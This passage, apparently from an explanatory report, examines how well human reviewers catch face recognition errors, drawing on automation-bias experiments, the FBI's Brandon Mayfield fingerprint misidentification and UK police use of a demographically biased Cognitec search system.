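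Labels may have produced Fysh and Bindemann's result by distracting people from the faces, which would make them worse at telling faces apart, or by making them readier to give the answer the label suggested. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, used signal detection theory to separate these two effects. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper questionnaire with 12 difficult pairs of faces and a seven-point scale. For each pair, half of those who saw labels read "same person" and half read "different people".

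When pairs were labelled "same", volunteers falsely matched 25% of different-person pairs and correctly matched 72% of same-person pairs. When pairs were labelled "different", the figures were 17% and 66%. Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart, did not differ reliably between the labels, or from that of volunteers who saw no label. The labels changed response bias, making volunteers more willing to call a pair a match under "same" than under "different". In the middle of the scale the shift was a full step, enough to turn "not sure" into "somewhat certain this is the same person".

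Some of the volunteers had read that the labels came from a computer, and others that they came from a person. More volunteers distrusted identifications by other people (18%) than by computers (8%), but the labels had nearly the same effect in both groups. So at least part of what looks like automation bias may be a general tendency to accept an earlier answer, and a colleague's opinion could mislead people just as much.

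Neither experiment shows that a label is harmful in practice, because the assistants were unrealistically inaccurate. Howard's labels were right half the time, so they carried no information and participants were wrong to be influenced by them at all. When a machine is right on 97.6% of pairs, people should rely heavily on its answer, and Carragher and Hancock's participants relied on it too little.

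### When impostors are rare

In most face-matching tests, half the pairs show different people. At a border, almost everyone is the rightful holder of the passport, and people who expect genuine pairs become worse at noticing the exceptions. Papesh and Goldinger found that participants missed about 25% of different-person pairs when these made up half of the test, but nearly 50% when they made up a tenth. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) report in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* that security professionals show the effect too. Accuracy on different-person pairs also falls during long sessions. Overall accuracy hides the problem because, when a tenth of pairs are impostors, a reviewer who always says "same" is right on 90% of pairs but catches no impostors.

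Mueller and colleagues tested this problem more realistically. They used 160 pairs of faces, 16 of which showed different people, and the faces reflected the ethnic mix of London, where the participants lived. The researchers used the actual output of a real network, which made no errors on these pairs, and told participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate on similar ones. Each person judged a pair alone, then saw the network's answer and judged the pair again. One group of 54 saw the network's similarity score, and another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

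Both groups improved by about the same amount, and nobody reached 100%, although that was possible. The groups differed in bias. Those who saw only "match" or "mismatch" shifted towards saying "same" within the first 40 pairs, while those who saw scores shifted less and more slowly. This shift appeared in the judgements people made before they saw the network's answer for the pair, so a long run of "match" answers may have affected how they looked at the next face.

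The rarity of impostors could by itself explain much of the drift towards answering "same". A third group of 111 people, who judged the same pairs without a machine, leaned towards "same" about as much as the group that saw only the machine's verdicts. The clearest difference is that people who saw scores leaned that way less than either of these groups. The three groups took part in separate experiments, so chance differences between them may also have contributed to these results.

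### Trust, confidence and haste

In the 2024 experiment with 160 Americans, 130 said beforehand that they trusted the assistant to help them. Their median improvement was 10 points, against 6.25 for the 30 who did not trust it. But the trusting participants corrected 53% of its errors, while the others corrected 67%. Because the assistant was usually right, the trusting participants gained more by accepting its correct answers than they lost by missing its errors. With a poor system, the same trust would reduce accuracy. Mueller and colleagues found no link between trust and performance, but they asked about trust in AI in general, whereas Carragher and colleagues asked about the system participants would use.

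Of the 160 people, 37 scored above the assistant's 95%, and 15 of those made no mistakes. With only 40 pairs, some of this must be luck. If everyone had been an equally good reviewer, with the average rates in the table above, about 18 people would have beaten the assistant by chance and three or four would have had a perfect score. The real numbers were at least twice as high, so people seem to differ in how well they review. Those who equalled or beat the assistant had averaged 85.7% without help, compared with 79.2% for the rest. Higher trust was also associated with higher aided accuracy. Nobody retested the 37 to see whether they would beat the assistant again.

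An employer could not find such people by asking them, because participants' confidence in their own ability was unrelated to how well they did, whether they rated it before or after the unaided phase. Participants did foresee the general result. They knew that the assistant was right on 95% of pairs, but they predicted on average that they would score 81.5% with its help, and only 12 of the 160 expected to do better than the assistant.

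Confidence about a single pair is more informative, but not enough to justify overruling a good machine. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people 78 difficult pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants first answered alone and rated their confidence, then saw the answer of an assistant that was right on 92.3% of pairs. Their unaided guesses were right 57% of the time and their "definitely" answers 74%, so even when they felt certain, they were less reliable than the assistant was on average.

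People switched to the assistant's answer mainly when they were unsure of their own. When the assistant was right, they switched on 30% of the pairs where they had guessed and 7% of those where they had felt certain. When it was wrong, the shares were almost the same, 33% and 7%, so people's doubts about their own answers were a poor guide to whether the assistant had erred.

Participants relied on the assistant more when they had less time, changing their answer on 17.7% of pairs after a two-second look and 14.8% after a ten-second look. Their first answers were also less accurate after two seconds, so the assistant helped them most at that limit, and final accuracy was similar, at 77.6% after two seconds and 79.8% after ten. It is unclear whether haste also makes people accept more of the machine's errors. There was a slight trend in that direction, but it was not statistically reliable,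 and each time limit included only two machine errors. Even ten seconds is a short time for a decision that could lead to an arrest.

### Choosing from a list of lookalikes

Identification searches give the reviewer a list of candidates instead of a single pair. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) copied the task of Australian passport staff, who check whether an applicant already holds a passport under another name. Commercial software searched a database of more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of these faces with an earlier photograph of the applicant. For adults, the earlier photograph was almost ten years older on average.

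Students gave the right answer on 45.1% of lists for adults, 41.1% for adolescents and 39.0% for children. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% but caught no frauds. The 24 passport staff, who used this kind of software in their work and had eight years' experience on average, did no better than untrained people. Seven specialist examiners scored about 20 points higher. The group is small, but its result fits the strong results of forensic examiners on pairs of photographs, and it suggests that selection and thorough training matter more than years in the job.

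The software and the photographs are more than a decade old. Newer software finds the right person more often, but it should also be better at finding lookalikes, so the reviewer's task may not get easier. The lists also lacked the rank order and scores that real software can display. Half of them contained the applicant, whereas true matches are very rare in real fraud checks.

A working reviewer usually has more evidence than photographs. Passport staff examine the candidate list as one of several checks on an application. An officer at a desk can ask questions, and Howard and colleagues point out that people can notice suspicious behaviour or rule out a match on other grounds. All these experiments removed such evidence to measure face comparison by itself. They give good reason to doubt that a second look at the same two faces will catch a machine's errors, but they don't measure how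 well an officer does when able to question the traveller.

### What might help the reviewer

Telling people how accurate the system was made no detectable difference in Carragher and Hancock's experiments. Neither did adding a similarity score to the answer, although participants could have taken a score close to the threshold as a sign that the machine might be wrong. The score did not make Mueller's participants more accurate either, but it made their confidence more sensible. They changed their ratings most when the network's score was far from its threshold and least when it was close, whereas people who saw only a verdict changed theirs by the same amount on every pair. Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing the score. That seems reasonable, but their network made no errors, so their study could not show whether the score helps people catch them.

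Another remedy is to have people give their own answer before they see the machine's. Both Mueller and Hua did this, and in both experiments the final decisions were still less accurate than the machine's. In Hua's experiment, people also abandoned correct first answers when the machine was wrong, which reduced their accuracy on those pairs by 31% to 45% of its starting level. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the machine's answer from the start, so judging first could have helped somewhat without the experiments showing it. But it doesn't solve the problem when people can revise their first answer and make the final decision.

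In all of these experiments, the person made the final decision. Carragher and Hancock propose using a formula to combine the person's and the machine's separate judgements, weighting each by its past accuracy, with some way for the person to flag an egregious error. This would extend independent averaging to everyday checks, but it has not been tried with their assistants. Mueller and colleagues suggest teaching reviewers what kinds of mistake a particular system makes. None of the teams told reviewers after each decision whether they had been right to overrule the machine, and officers at real borders seldom find out either.

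## Whether reviewers catch the machine's false matches

Most of the machine errors in those experiments were artificial, so the results can't show how easily people spot the false matches that a current commercial system makes. Edakoth and colleagues tested this for the US Department of Homeland Security in 2026 by showing 801 untrained volunteers false matches from four commercial algorithms. The volunteers caught most of them, but fewer when the algorithms used stricter thresholds.

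### Choosing the pairs

Each algorithm scores similarity on its own scale, so to compare them the team worked out the thresholds at which each had a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. They used passport-style photographs of about 2,090 people, which gave roughly 2.2 million comparisons per algorithm. Each of the four algorithms missed at most 1% of same-person pairs at every threshold.

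The four thresholds define three bands of false matches. A pair in the loosest band counts as a match at 1 in 1,000 but not at 1 in 10,000. A pair in the strictest band counts as a match at 1 in 100,000 but not at 1 in a million. After removing twins, the team took three pairs from each band for each algorithm, almost always the three highest-scoring. They added three same-person pairs, the lowest-scoring ones that passed the one-in-a-million threshold.

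Each volunteer judged the 12 pairs for one algorithm, in random order, on a seven-point scale of certainty. They had no time limit, and most finished within ten minutes. They did not see the machine's answer, so automation bias could not affect them. The results below count "not sure" as "different".

### What the reviewers accepted

| Band | False matches accepted | False matches caught | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
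|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000) | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| Middle (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000) | 10% | 90% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| Strictest (1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million) | 21% | 79% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The middle band's percentages are calculated from its d′ and c. Reviewers did only slightly worse in the middle band than in the loosest, and most of the decline came in the strictest band.

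Figures from Edakoth and colleagues show that detection rates fell from about 91% to 79% at the strictest setting, so the share of false matches that reviewers missed more than doubled. The researchers describe this correctly in one part of the paper, but in another they write that detection rates "dropped by more than half".

They also interpret the fall in response bias as a sign that reviewers became more willing to answer "same" in the strictest band. But reviewers saw the bands mixed together and didn't know which band a pair came from, so they could hardly have changed their standard between bands. Both d′ and c are calculated using the same result for same-person pairs in every band, so both fall automatically when reviewers accept more false matches.

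Reviewers recognised only 67% of the same-person pairs, although the machines had scored these pairs higher than any pair of strangers. These were the hardest same-person pairs that the machines still matched, so reviewers would do better on ordinary ones. Three quarters of the pairs in each set showed different people, which may also have made reviewers expect strangers.

The experiment probably made false matches easier to catch than they are on the job. A border officer sees few impostors and usually knows that the machine has declared a match, and both make people more likely to answer "same". The photographs were also sharp, frontal and evenly lit. But the team chose the most difficult pairs in each band, and trained examiners would probably catch more. The 79% is therefore a poor forecast for any particular workplace, but it shows that ordinary people can see many errors that good algorithms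 make.

### How many errors are left after review

Reviewers miss a larger share of false matches at a stricter threshold, but they also have far fewer to deal with. Suppose a system compares a million pairs of strangers, as it would in one search of a million-person gallery for somebody who isn't there. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, it makes 1,000 false matches. About 900 fall in the loosest band, 90 in the middle band and 9 in the strictest, and one scores higher still. At the acceptance rates in the table, the number left after review is:

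900 × 0.085 + 90 × 0.104 + 9 × 0.21 ≈ 88

Reviewers may or may not also accept the one remaining false match, because the experiment included no pairs that scored so high. The same sum for each threshold gives:

| Threshold set for a false match rate of | False matches per million before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 88–89 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 11–12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2–3 |
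| 1 in a million | 1 | 0–1 |

The strict settings leave far fewer errors. As long as people judge a given pair the same way at every setting, a stricter threshold cannot leave more errors, because every false match that passes it would also pass a looser one. Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings unintentionally increase risk where a workflow relies on human review. That goes too far if it means that an agency should loosen its threshold to help its reviewers. The real danger is assuming that reviewers will catch nine in ten false matches at any setting.

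In the table, adding a reviewer at a threshold of 1 in 1,000 is about as effective as moving to 1 in 10,000 without review. The first leaves 88 or 89 errors and the second leaves 100. Review is less effective than tightening the threshold at the strict end, where it reduces ten errors to two or three, while a threshold ten times stricter reduces them to one.

Both methods also reject some true matches. For every million same-person pairs, the algorithms in this study missed at most 10,000 at any of the four thresholds, leaving about 990,000 for reviewers. If reviewers rejected a third of those, as they did in the experiment, they would turn away about 327,000 rightful holders. That estimate is surely far too high, because the experiment used only the lowest-scoring pairs. If they rejected a third of the lowest-scoring 1% and none of the rest, they would turn away about 3,300. The study gives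 no way to tell where the true number lies between these figures.

How much this matters depends on how many strangers the system compares for each true match. Suppose a million travellers include 100 impostors, each using a stranger's passport. If the machine falsely matches 1 in 1,000 strangers, it would let through 0.1 impostors on average, so reviewing every match would almost never catch anyone and would delay thousands of honest travellers. A police search may compare up to a million strangers and at most one right person. In a million-person gallery, with a threshold that falsely matches 1 in 100,000 strangers, review would remove seven or eight of the ten wrong candidates. Two or three would remain, so most of the matches that survived review would still be wrong, and the reviewer might also reject the right person.

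### Equally accurate algorithms, different errors

The four algorithms had similar accuracy, but reviewers caught some algorithms' errors more easily than others'. These acceptance rates are calculated from each algorithm's d′ and c.

| Algorithm | Loosest band | Middle band | Strictest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| B | 7% | 11% | 24% |
| C | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 17% |

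Edakoth and colleagues conclude that buyers should consider not only how many errors an algorithm makes but also how well people can catch them, which existing test standards don't measure. The idea is sensible, but the evidence for a difference between these four products is weak. Each percentage in the table comes from about 200 people looking at the same three pairs of faces, so Algorithm C's 29% could be due to one pair of strangers who look extremely alike. The significance tests account for chance differences between reviewers, but not for chance differences in the pairs each algorithm supplied.

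The decline in the strictest band is better supported because it appeared with all four algorithms. But some pairs appeared in more than one set, and the strictest band had only nine distinct pairs in total. The researchers ask for a test with more pairs in each band before anyone judges a specific algorithm.

### Why a better search gives harder errors

A search keeps the strangers that the machine scores highest and discards everyone else, so the faces that reach a reviewer are not typical strangers. A simple model shows how alike they should look. Suppose that, across pairs of strangers, both the machine's score and the resemblance that people see follow bell curves, with a correlation of *r* between them. If a pair's score is *z* standard deviations above average, then on average:

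resemblance to human eyes = *r* × *z* standard deviations above average

One pair of strangers in 1,000 scores at least 3.1 standard deviations above average, and one in a million scores at least 4.75. If *r* is 0.6, pairs with these scores look 1.9 and 2.9 standard deviations more alike than average. If *r* is 0.2, the figures are 0.6 and just under 1, and most people would easily tell the strangers apart.

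A stricter threshold raises *z*. So does a larger gallery when the system returns a fixed number of candidates, because the best match among a million strangers will usually score higher than the best among a thousand. An improved algorithm can make errors harder to catch by raising *r*, if it becomes better at finding people who really look alike. But an algorithm could also become more accurate by using details that people ignore, and its few remaining errors might then be obvious to a person. Edakoth and colleagues similarly suggest that their four products differ because some rely more than others on the features people use.

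The pairs in the strictest band seem to have been unusually hard. The reviewers' d′ of 1.24 was below the 1.64 to 1.75 that people score on the revised Glasgow Face Matching Test, whose makers used human judgements to choose difficult pairs. The comparison is only approximate because the two tests have different same-person pairs.

In *Are contemporary facial recognition algorithms making human facial comparison performance worse*, Clothier, Michalski and colleagues (2024) studied whether better software makes candidate lists harder to review. Edakoth and colleagues cite the study as evidence that new algorithms can make human review harder, and they expect the decline they measured on single pairs to extend to candidate lists. Review was already difficult with older software. In 2015 White and colleagues estimated that if professional staff did no better than the students in their study,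 a search followed by human review would be only half as accurate as the software's benchmark results suggested.

A better search is also more likely to put the right person on the list, so this doesn't mean the older software was the better choice. The problem is greatest when the right person isn't in the gallery and every candidate is a lookalike.

### The FBI and Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

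That happened with a fingerprint in 2004. On 11 March, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent the FBI, through Interpol, an image of a fingerprint from the bag. The US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General later reconstructed what followed in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

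An FBI examiner, Terry Green, marked features of the print and searched databases holding the fingerprints of more than 47 million people. One search returned 20 candidates. Green decided the fourth was the source of the print and, following normal practice, stopped comparing candidates. The fourth candidate was Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whose fingerprints were on file because police had arrested him as a teenager on a charge later dismissed. The man who had left the print, an Algerian called Ouhnane Daoud, was not in the database.

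FBI rules required a second examiner to verify the match. John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, verified it knowing Green's conclusion, and a unit chief, Michael Wieners, also agreed. Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, someone whose testimony a court may need. On 19 May a court-appointed expert, Kenneth Moses, also confirmed the match. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that the print was Daoud's. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General records that Mayfield spent 14 days in custody and that the FBI formally apologised to him and his family.

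The two men's fingerprints were extraordinarily similar. Green had charted 15 points where ridges ended or forked, and other FBI examiners later used ten of the same points to identify Daoud. The positions of these points and the number of ridges between them were broadly consistent with both men's prints. Moses said he had never seen or read of two people's prints sharing eight such points.

According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, similarity was only one cause of the mistake. After finding the ten points, the examiners began to see features in the blurred print because Mayfield's finger had them. Five of Green's 15 points matched nothing on Daoud's finger, and none of those five was among the seven features Green had marked before the search. The examiners also explained away differences. The upper left part of the print didn't fit Mayfield at all, so they decided it came from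 a separate touch, possibly by another finger or another person.

The report describes the same mechanism as the model above, warning that searching millions of prints will turn up the ones "most likely to confuse an examiner". A search selects people because their fingerprints resemble the one from the crime scene, while a detective using other means finds suspects without regard to that resemblance. A given degree of similarity is therefore weaker evidence when the candidate comes from a large search.

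Ken Smith spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints about certified fingerprint examiners. He told the investigators that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications, and that all but one began with a computer search. This fits the mechanism, but it is one man's recollection, and it doesn't show how many correct identifications also began with a computer search. If nearly all identifications did, nearly all the errors would too.

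It is harder to tell how much the reviewers influenced one another. None of their reviews was a blind test of the match. Wieners admitted that his high regard for his colleagues had biased him. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence that Massey's knowledge of Green's answer had caused the error, partly because Moses, who did not work for the FBI, made the same identification. Moses was protected from pressure by colleagues, but he also knew the FBI's answer and later described his mind shifting "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

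Mayfield's case involved trained examiners and a smudged fingerprint, so it can't be used to estimate how often people miss false matches between faces. It shows that experience and repeated checks aren't enough to protect against a close non-match. Close non-matches have since led to arrests after face searches too. The Inspector General's office recommended that examiners record the features they see in a print before comparing it with a candidate's, and that the FBI adopt blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's answer.

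Spanish examiners did catch the error. They compared Mayfield's prints with the one on the bag and reported a negative result on 13 April, more than three weeks before his arrest. Two days later, before finding out why the Spanish disagreed, the FBI laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident" in its match. It then sent Wieners to Madrid to explain the identification, but did not give the prints to a new examiner.

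## The UK police photo database and the question of impartiality

The FBI's examiners explained away the differences between Mayfield's finger and the print after they had settled on an answer. Software has no stake in a case. It applies the same calculation and threshold to everyone, without using a suspect's name or neighbourhood, which is the main reason for thinking it more impartial than a detective. The system that British police use to search their custody photographs is a good test of that idea because the UK's national measurement laboratory has published the system's error rates by ethnicity, sex and age, and police inspectors have examined the human checks that follow a search.

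### From a crime image to an investigating officer

UK police forces share an intelligence system called the Police National Database, which has had a facial search since 2013. The search uses an algorithm from the German company Cognitec. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test, a search starts with a still from a security camera, phone, doorbell or social media post. The software compares it with about 19 million photographs that police took of people in custody, some of whom were never convicted. A trained operator then looks through the candidate list. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer compares the faces again and considers the other evidence.

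UK police ran about 25,000 face searches of the photo database a month in late 2025. Their rules treat a match as intelligence, a lead that needs corroboration, rather than as evidence of identity. The operator's and the officer's checks are both sequential review, because the operator knows that the software picked the face and the officer knows that the operator agreed.

### What the laboratory measured

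The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports searches for 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. The gallery held about 180,000 custody photographs, split roughly equally among Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches, the volunteer's own photograph was in the gallery. Without a threshold, the software ranked that photograph first in all but three of these searches, so it was almost perfect at finding people of every group.

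The differences appeared in 3,914 further searches, in which the laboratory left out the volunteer's photograph, so any match was false. The "false positive identification rate" is the share of these searches that return at least one candidate scoring above the threshold. These are the rates at a threshold of 0.8 on Cognitec's scale, with the number of searches in every 10,000 that would return a false match.

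| Person sought | False positive rate | Per 10,000 searches with no true match |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| White women | 0.1% | 10 |
| White men | 0.0% | 0 |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 300 |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 530 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |

Among Black people, whose overall rate was 5.5%, there was a very large difference between women and men. The rate also varied with age: it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. The gap between white people and the other two groups is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between Asian and Black people is not statistically significant.

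These rates describe searches. They don't mean that 5.5% of matches to Black people are wrong, or that a Black person in the database has a 5.5% chance of a false match. A false match harms somebody in the gallery rather than the person in the crime image. The person harmed is usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the image, and police may now treat them as a suspect.

Newspapers reported that the system was wrong about 100 times as often for Black women as for white women. The gap is real, but the multiple is unreliable. The white error rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04%, as it would if one person accounted for all of the group's errors. Errors on one more white volunteer could have halved the multiple, which also changes with the threshold.

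| Threshold | Right person found, when present | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.70, the false match rate for Black people is about four times the rate for white people, and at 0.75 it is about ten times. A stricter threshold raises the ratio but produces fewer false matches in every group, so the number of false matches is a better guide to harm than the ratio.

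The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test gallery and has a different mix of people. If it matches the arrest figures that the National Physical Laboratory used, about 1% of its photographs show Black women and 13% show white women. That would be 190,000 images of Black women, six times as many as in the test, and 2.5 million of white women, 84 times as many. If we count only false matches within the same group and assume that comparisons are independent, a threshold of 0.80 would give a false match in roughly half of searches for a Black woman who is not in the database, and in 8% of such searches for a white woman. This estimate is crude, and the figure for white women rests on that one volunteer, but it suggests that in actual use the gap could be narrower than in the test and errors much more common.

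The National Physical Laboratory also concluded that the choice of people to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. It recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70 as though the people sought had the same demographic mix as people arrested. Black women, about 1% of arrests, then made up 9% of the top-ranked false candidates, and white men, 69% of arrests, made up 29%. Part of this disparity comes from the test gallery, which held equal numbers of each group. Arrests also determine who is at risk, because someone the police have never photographed can't appear on a candidate list.

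### How one threshold gives different error rates

Applying the same threshold to everyone can produce more false matches in one group than another, because scores differ between groups. Suppose that pairs of strangers score 0.30 on average in group A and 0.35 in group B, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. At a threshold of 0.70, the system falsely matches about 32 pairs per million in group A and 233 in group B, or seven times as many, although the difference in average scores would be hard to notice in a list. At 0.80, the figures are 0.3 and 3.4 per million, or twelve times as many. Cognitec's results follow the same pattern, in which a higher threshold produces fewer errors for both groups but a larger ratio between them.

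The training photographs are a likely cause of the shift. A network trained on few faces from a group learns fewer of the details that distinguish its members, so their templates are closer together. *Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification* (2023) describes an earlier experiment that fits this explanation. Researchers combined algorithms submitted to a 2006 test into one set from France, Germany and the United States and another from China, Japan and South Korea. Each set was more accurate on faces from its own part of the world.

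NIST's large 2019 study of demographic differences found that nearly all the algorithms it tested performed differently on faces of different races, though across the research as a whole the group that fares worst varies by algorithm. The top algorithms in NIST's current tables look much better. The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate* (2026) reports that the 16 leading algorithms each miss fewer than 1% of the people they should find, with false positives "held at 0.3 per cent". The tester chose that false positive rate, so it isn't an achievement of the algorithms, and an overall rate can hide differences between groups. Another part of the same article, in Policing Insight, puts the leaders' false positive rates slightly higher for non-white faces than for white ones, but still below 0.5%.

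That would be fewer than 50 wrong results per 10,000 searches, compared with Cognitec's 400 and 550, although the comparison is loose because the photographs and galleries were different. Lower accuracy on non-white faces is still a problem for the national photo database, although the article also suggests that the systems in use in the UK no longer have it.

### People and faces of other races

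Decades of experiments have found that people recognise faces of their own race more accurately than others, which psychologists call the other-race effect. In the comparison that used 2006 algorithms, this effect was small in people, while both sets of algorithms became sharply less accurate on faces from the other region. People were also more accurate than the algorithms in every condition. These algorithms were therefore less fair than people, though another biased machine might still be fairer than the person it replaces.

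*Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification* repeated the comparison with modern software. The team started with 83 pairs of photographs of Black and white people that were difficult for an open-source network from 2019, then kept the 20 pairs on which untrained people made the worst errors, ten for each race. The full group of 54 Black and 51 white participants had median AUCs between 0.60 and 0.67, not far above chance. Two commercial algorithms, from Idemia and Rank One Computing, made no errors on either race.

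This is good evidence that the best software can beat untrained people at comparing clear frontal photographs of both races, but weak evidence about whether the software or people are more biased. The researchers chose pairs that were equally difficult for Black and white participants, so the other-race effect could hardly show up. Ten pairs per race are also too few to reveal a small racial difference in the software's performance. Other networks did much worse on the same pairs. One open-source program had an AUC of 1.00 on the white faces and 0.72 on the Black ones.

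Software can also have a perfect AUC for each race and still show the kind of bias that the British test found. Suppose that pairs of photographs of white strangers score up to 0.4, pairs of Black strangers score up to 0.7, and pairs showing the same person always score at least 0.8. The AUC is 1.00 for both races, yet a threshold of 0.65 would produce false matches only among Black people. Cognitec's software likewise ranked nearly everyone correctly but gave very unequal false positive rates when it applied a threshold.

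Bias in a national algorithm is a wider problem than bias in one officer, because it skews every force's searches in the same direction. An officer who has trouble recognising Black or Asian faces affects only their own cases, and a colleague with different experience may notice the mistakes.

### Correcting a bias that police had measured

The best argument for the software is that its bias is easy to measure and correct. Nobody can test a detective on 3,914 searches overnight, or change a detective's standard by adjusting a setting. In Britain, the claim that the bias is easy to measure has held up well. The laboratory found which groups were at risk and showed that a threshold of 0.90 removed every false match in its test. That threshold still affected groups unequally, missing 13% of the Black people who were in the gallery, 9% of the white people and 2% of the Asian people. A missed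 match may leave a victim's case unsolved, but it doesn't put an innocent person under suspicion.

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey reconstructed the police response from documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces nationally. Chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, and the council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the change the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The inspectors' later account dates both the announcement of the increase and the reversal to November 2024.

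The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced potential matches from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches were surely false, and removing those was the purpose of the change, but others were correct. On the sharp photographs that the laboratory's volunteers posed for, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lost fewer than two true matches in a hundred. Dark or blurred stills get lower scores even for the right person, so police could lose far more true matches from the same change. The published figures don't separate good leads from bad ones, so they aren't enough to judge whether the reversal was reasonable.

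The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The Home Office has disclosed that at the operational setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. If the threshold is 0.75, the actual rates are more than four times the reported 4.0% and 5.5%.

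Outsiders had little chance to object. The deputy information commissioner, whose office enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), she called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator sooner. As early as 2022, Home Office tests had found more false positives for women than for men.

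The longer-term remedy is a new algorithm from Idemia. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of its test, the algorithm can search with high accuracy at settings that show no significant demographic variation. Cognitec's false positive rates also showed no significant variation at a setting of 0.85, even though the rate was 0.6% for Black people and zero for white people, because the laboratory had only 401 volunteers and could not rule out chance for a gap of that size. The new algorithm would be better if it found more of the people being sought at a setting strict enough to protect others from false matches.

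In December 2025 the Home Office expected to test the replacement algorithm early the next year. By November 2026 it planned to make it available in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The government also promised a law requiring police to show independent evidence that their systems are not biased. More than two years after police chiefs learned of the problem, officers were still searching with the old algorithm. Bias is easier to correct in a machine than in a person only if whoever controls the threshold is willing to accept fewer leads.

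### Whether the two human checks removed the bias

In response to the test results, the Home Office said that checks by the operator and the investigating officer protect the public from the algorithm's bias. The laboratory did not test these checks, and no published study measures how many false matches they catch for each ethnic group.

Reviewers who reject the same share of false results for every group would greatly reduce the number of innocent people who come under suspicion, but the ratio between the groups would stay the same. If they reject 90%, the 4, 400 and 550 wrong searches per 10,000 become 0.4, 40 and 55. To reduce the Black figure from 550 to 4, the white figure before review, they would have to reject more than 99%. In tests by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers rejected between 79% and 91% of false matches under easier conditions. If reviewers are mostly white and show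 the usual other-race effect, their checks could increase the ratio between the groups.

HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, examined these checks at seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026 and published its findings in November. Experienced investigators generally understood that they had to corroborate a match, but some junior colleagues didn't. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspectors on a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software, "which led to inappropriate investigative action". Inspectors also found photographs in the searchable gallery that police should have deleted.

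The Home Office published a survey of 779 database users alongside the inspection. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that nearly two thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. Only 13% of eligible users replied, so the exact shares may be wrong. But most of the existing training and guidance is intended for database users, and the investigators who make the second check, and who may then arrest someone, have less of both.

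Audits should reveal where the checks fail. Forces must audit 1% of their searches, but LBC also reports figures from the chiefs' council showing that few can prove they do.

| Audit result | Forces in England and Wales |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number | 2 |
| Audited more than 1% | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

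Only 12 of the 43 forces had shown that they did what the rules require. Some of the 22 may have done audits without reporting them properly, but nobody at national level could have learned anything from those audits.

### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

DIGIT reports that in December 2025 the elected commissioners who oversee police forces responded to the laboratory's findings by saying there was no evidence that the bias had harmed anyone in an individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". On 8 January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer of south Asian heritage, at his parents' home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that officers handcuffed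 him and held him for almost ten hours before releasing him at 2am.

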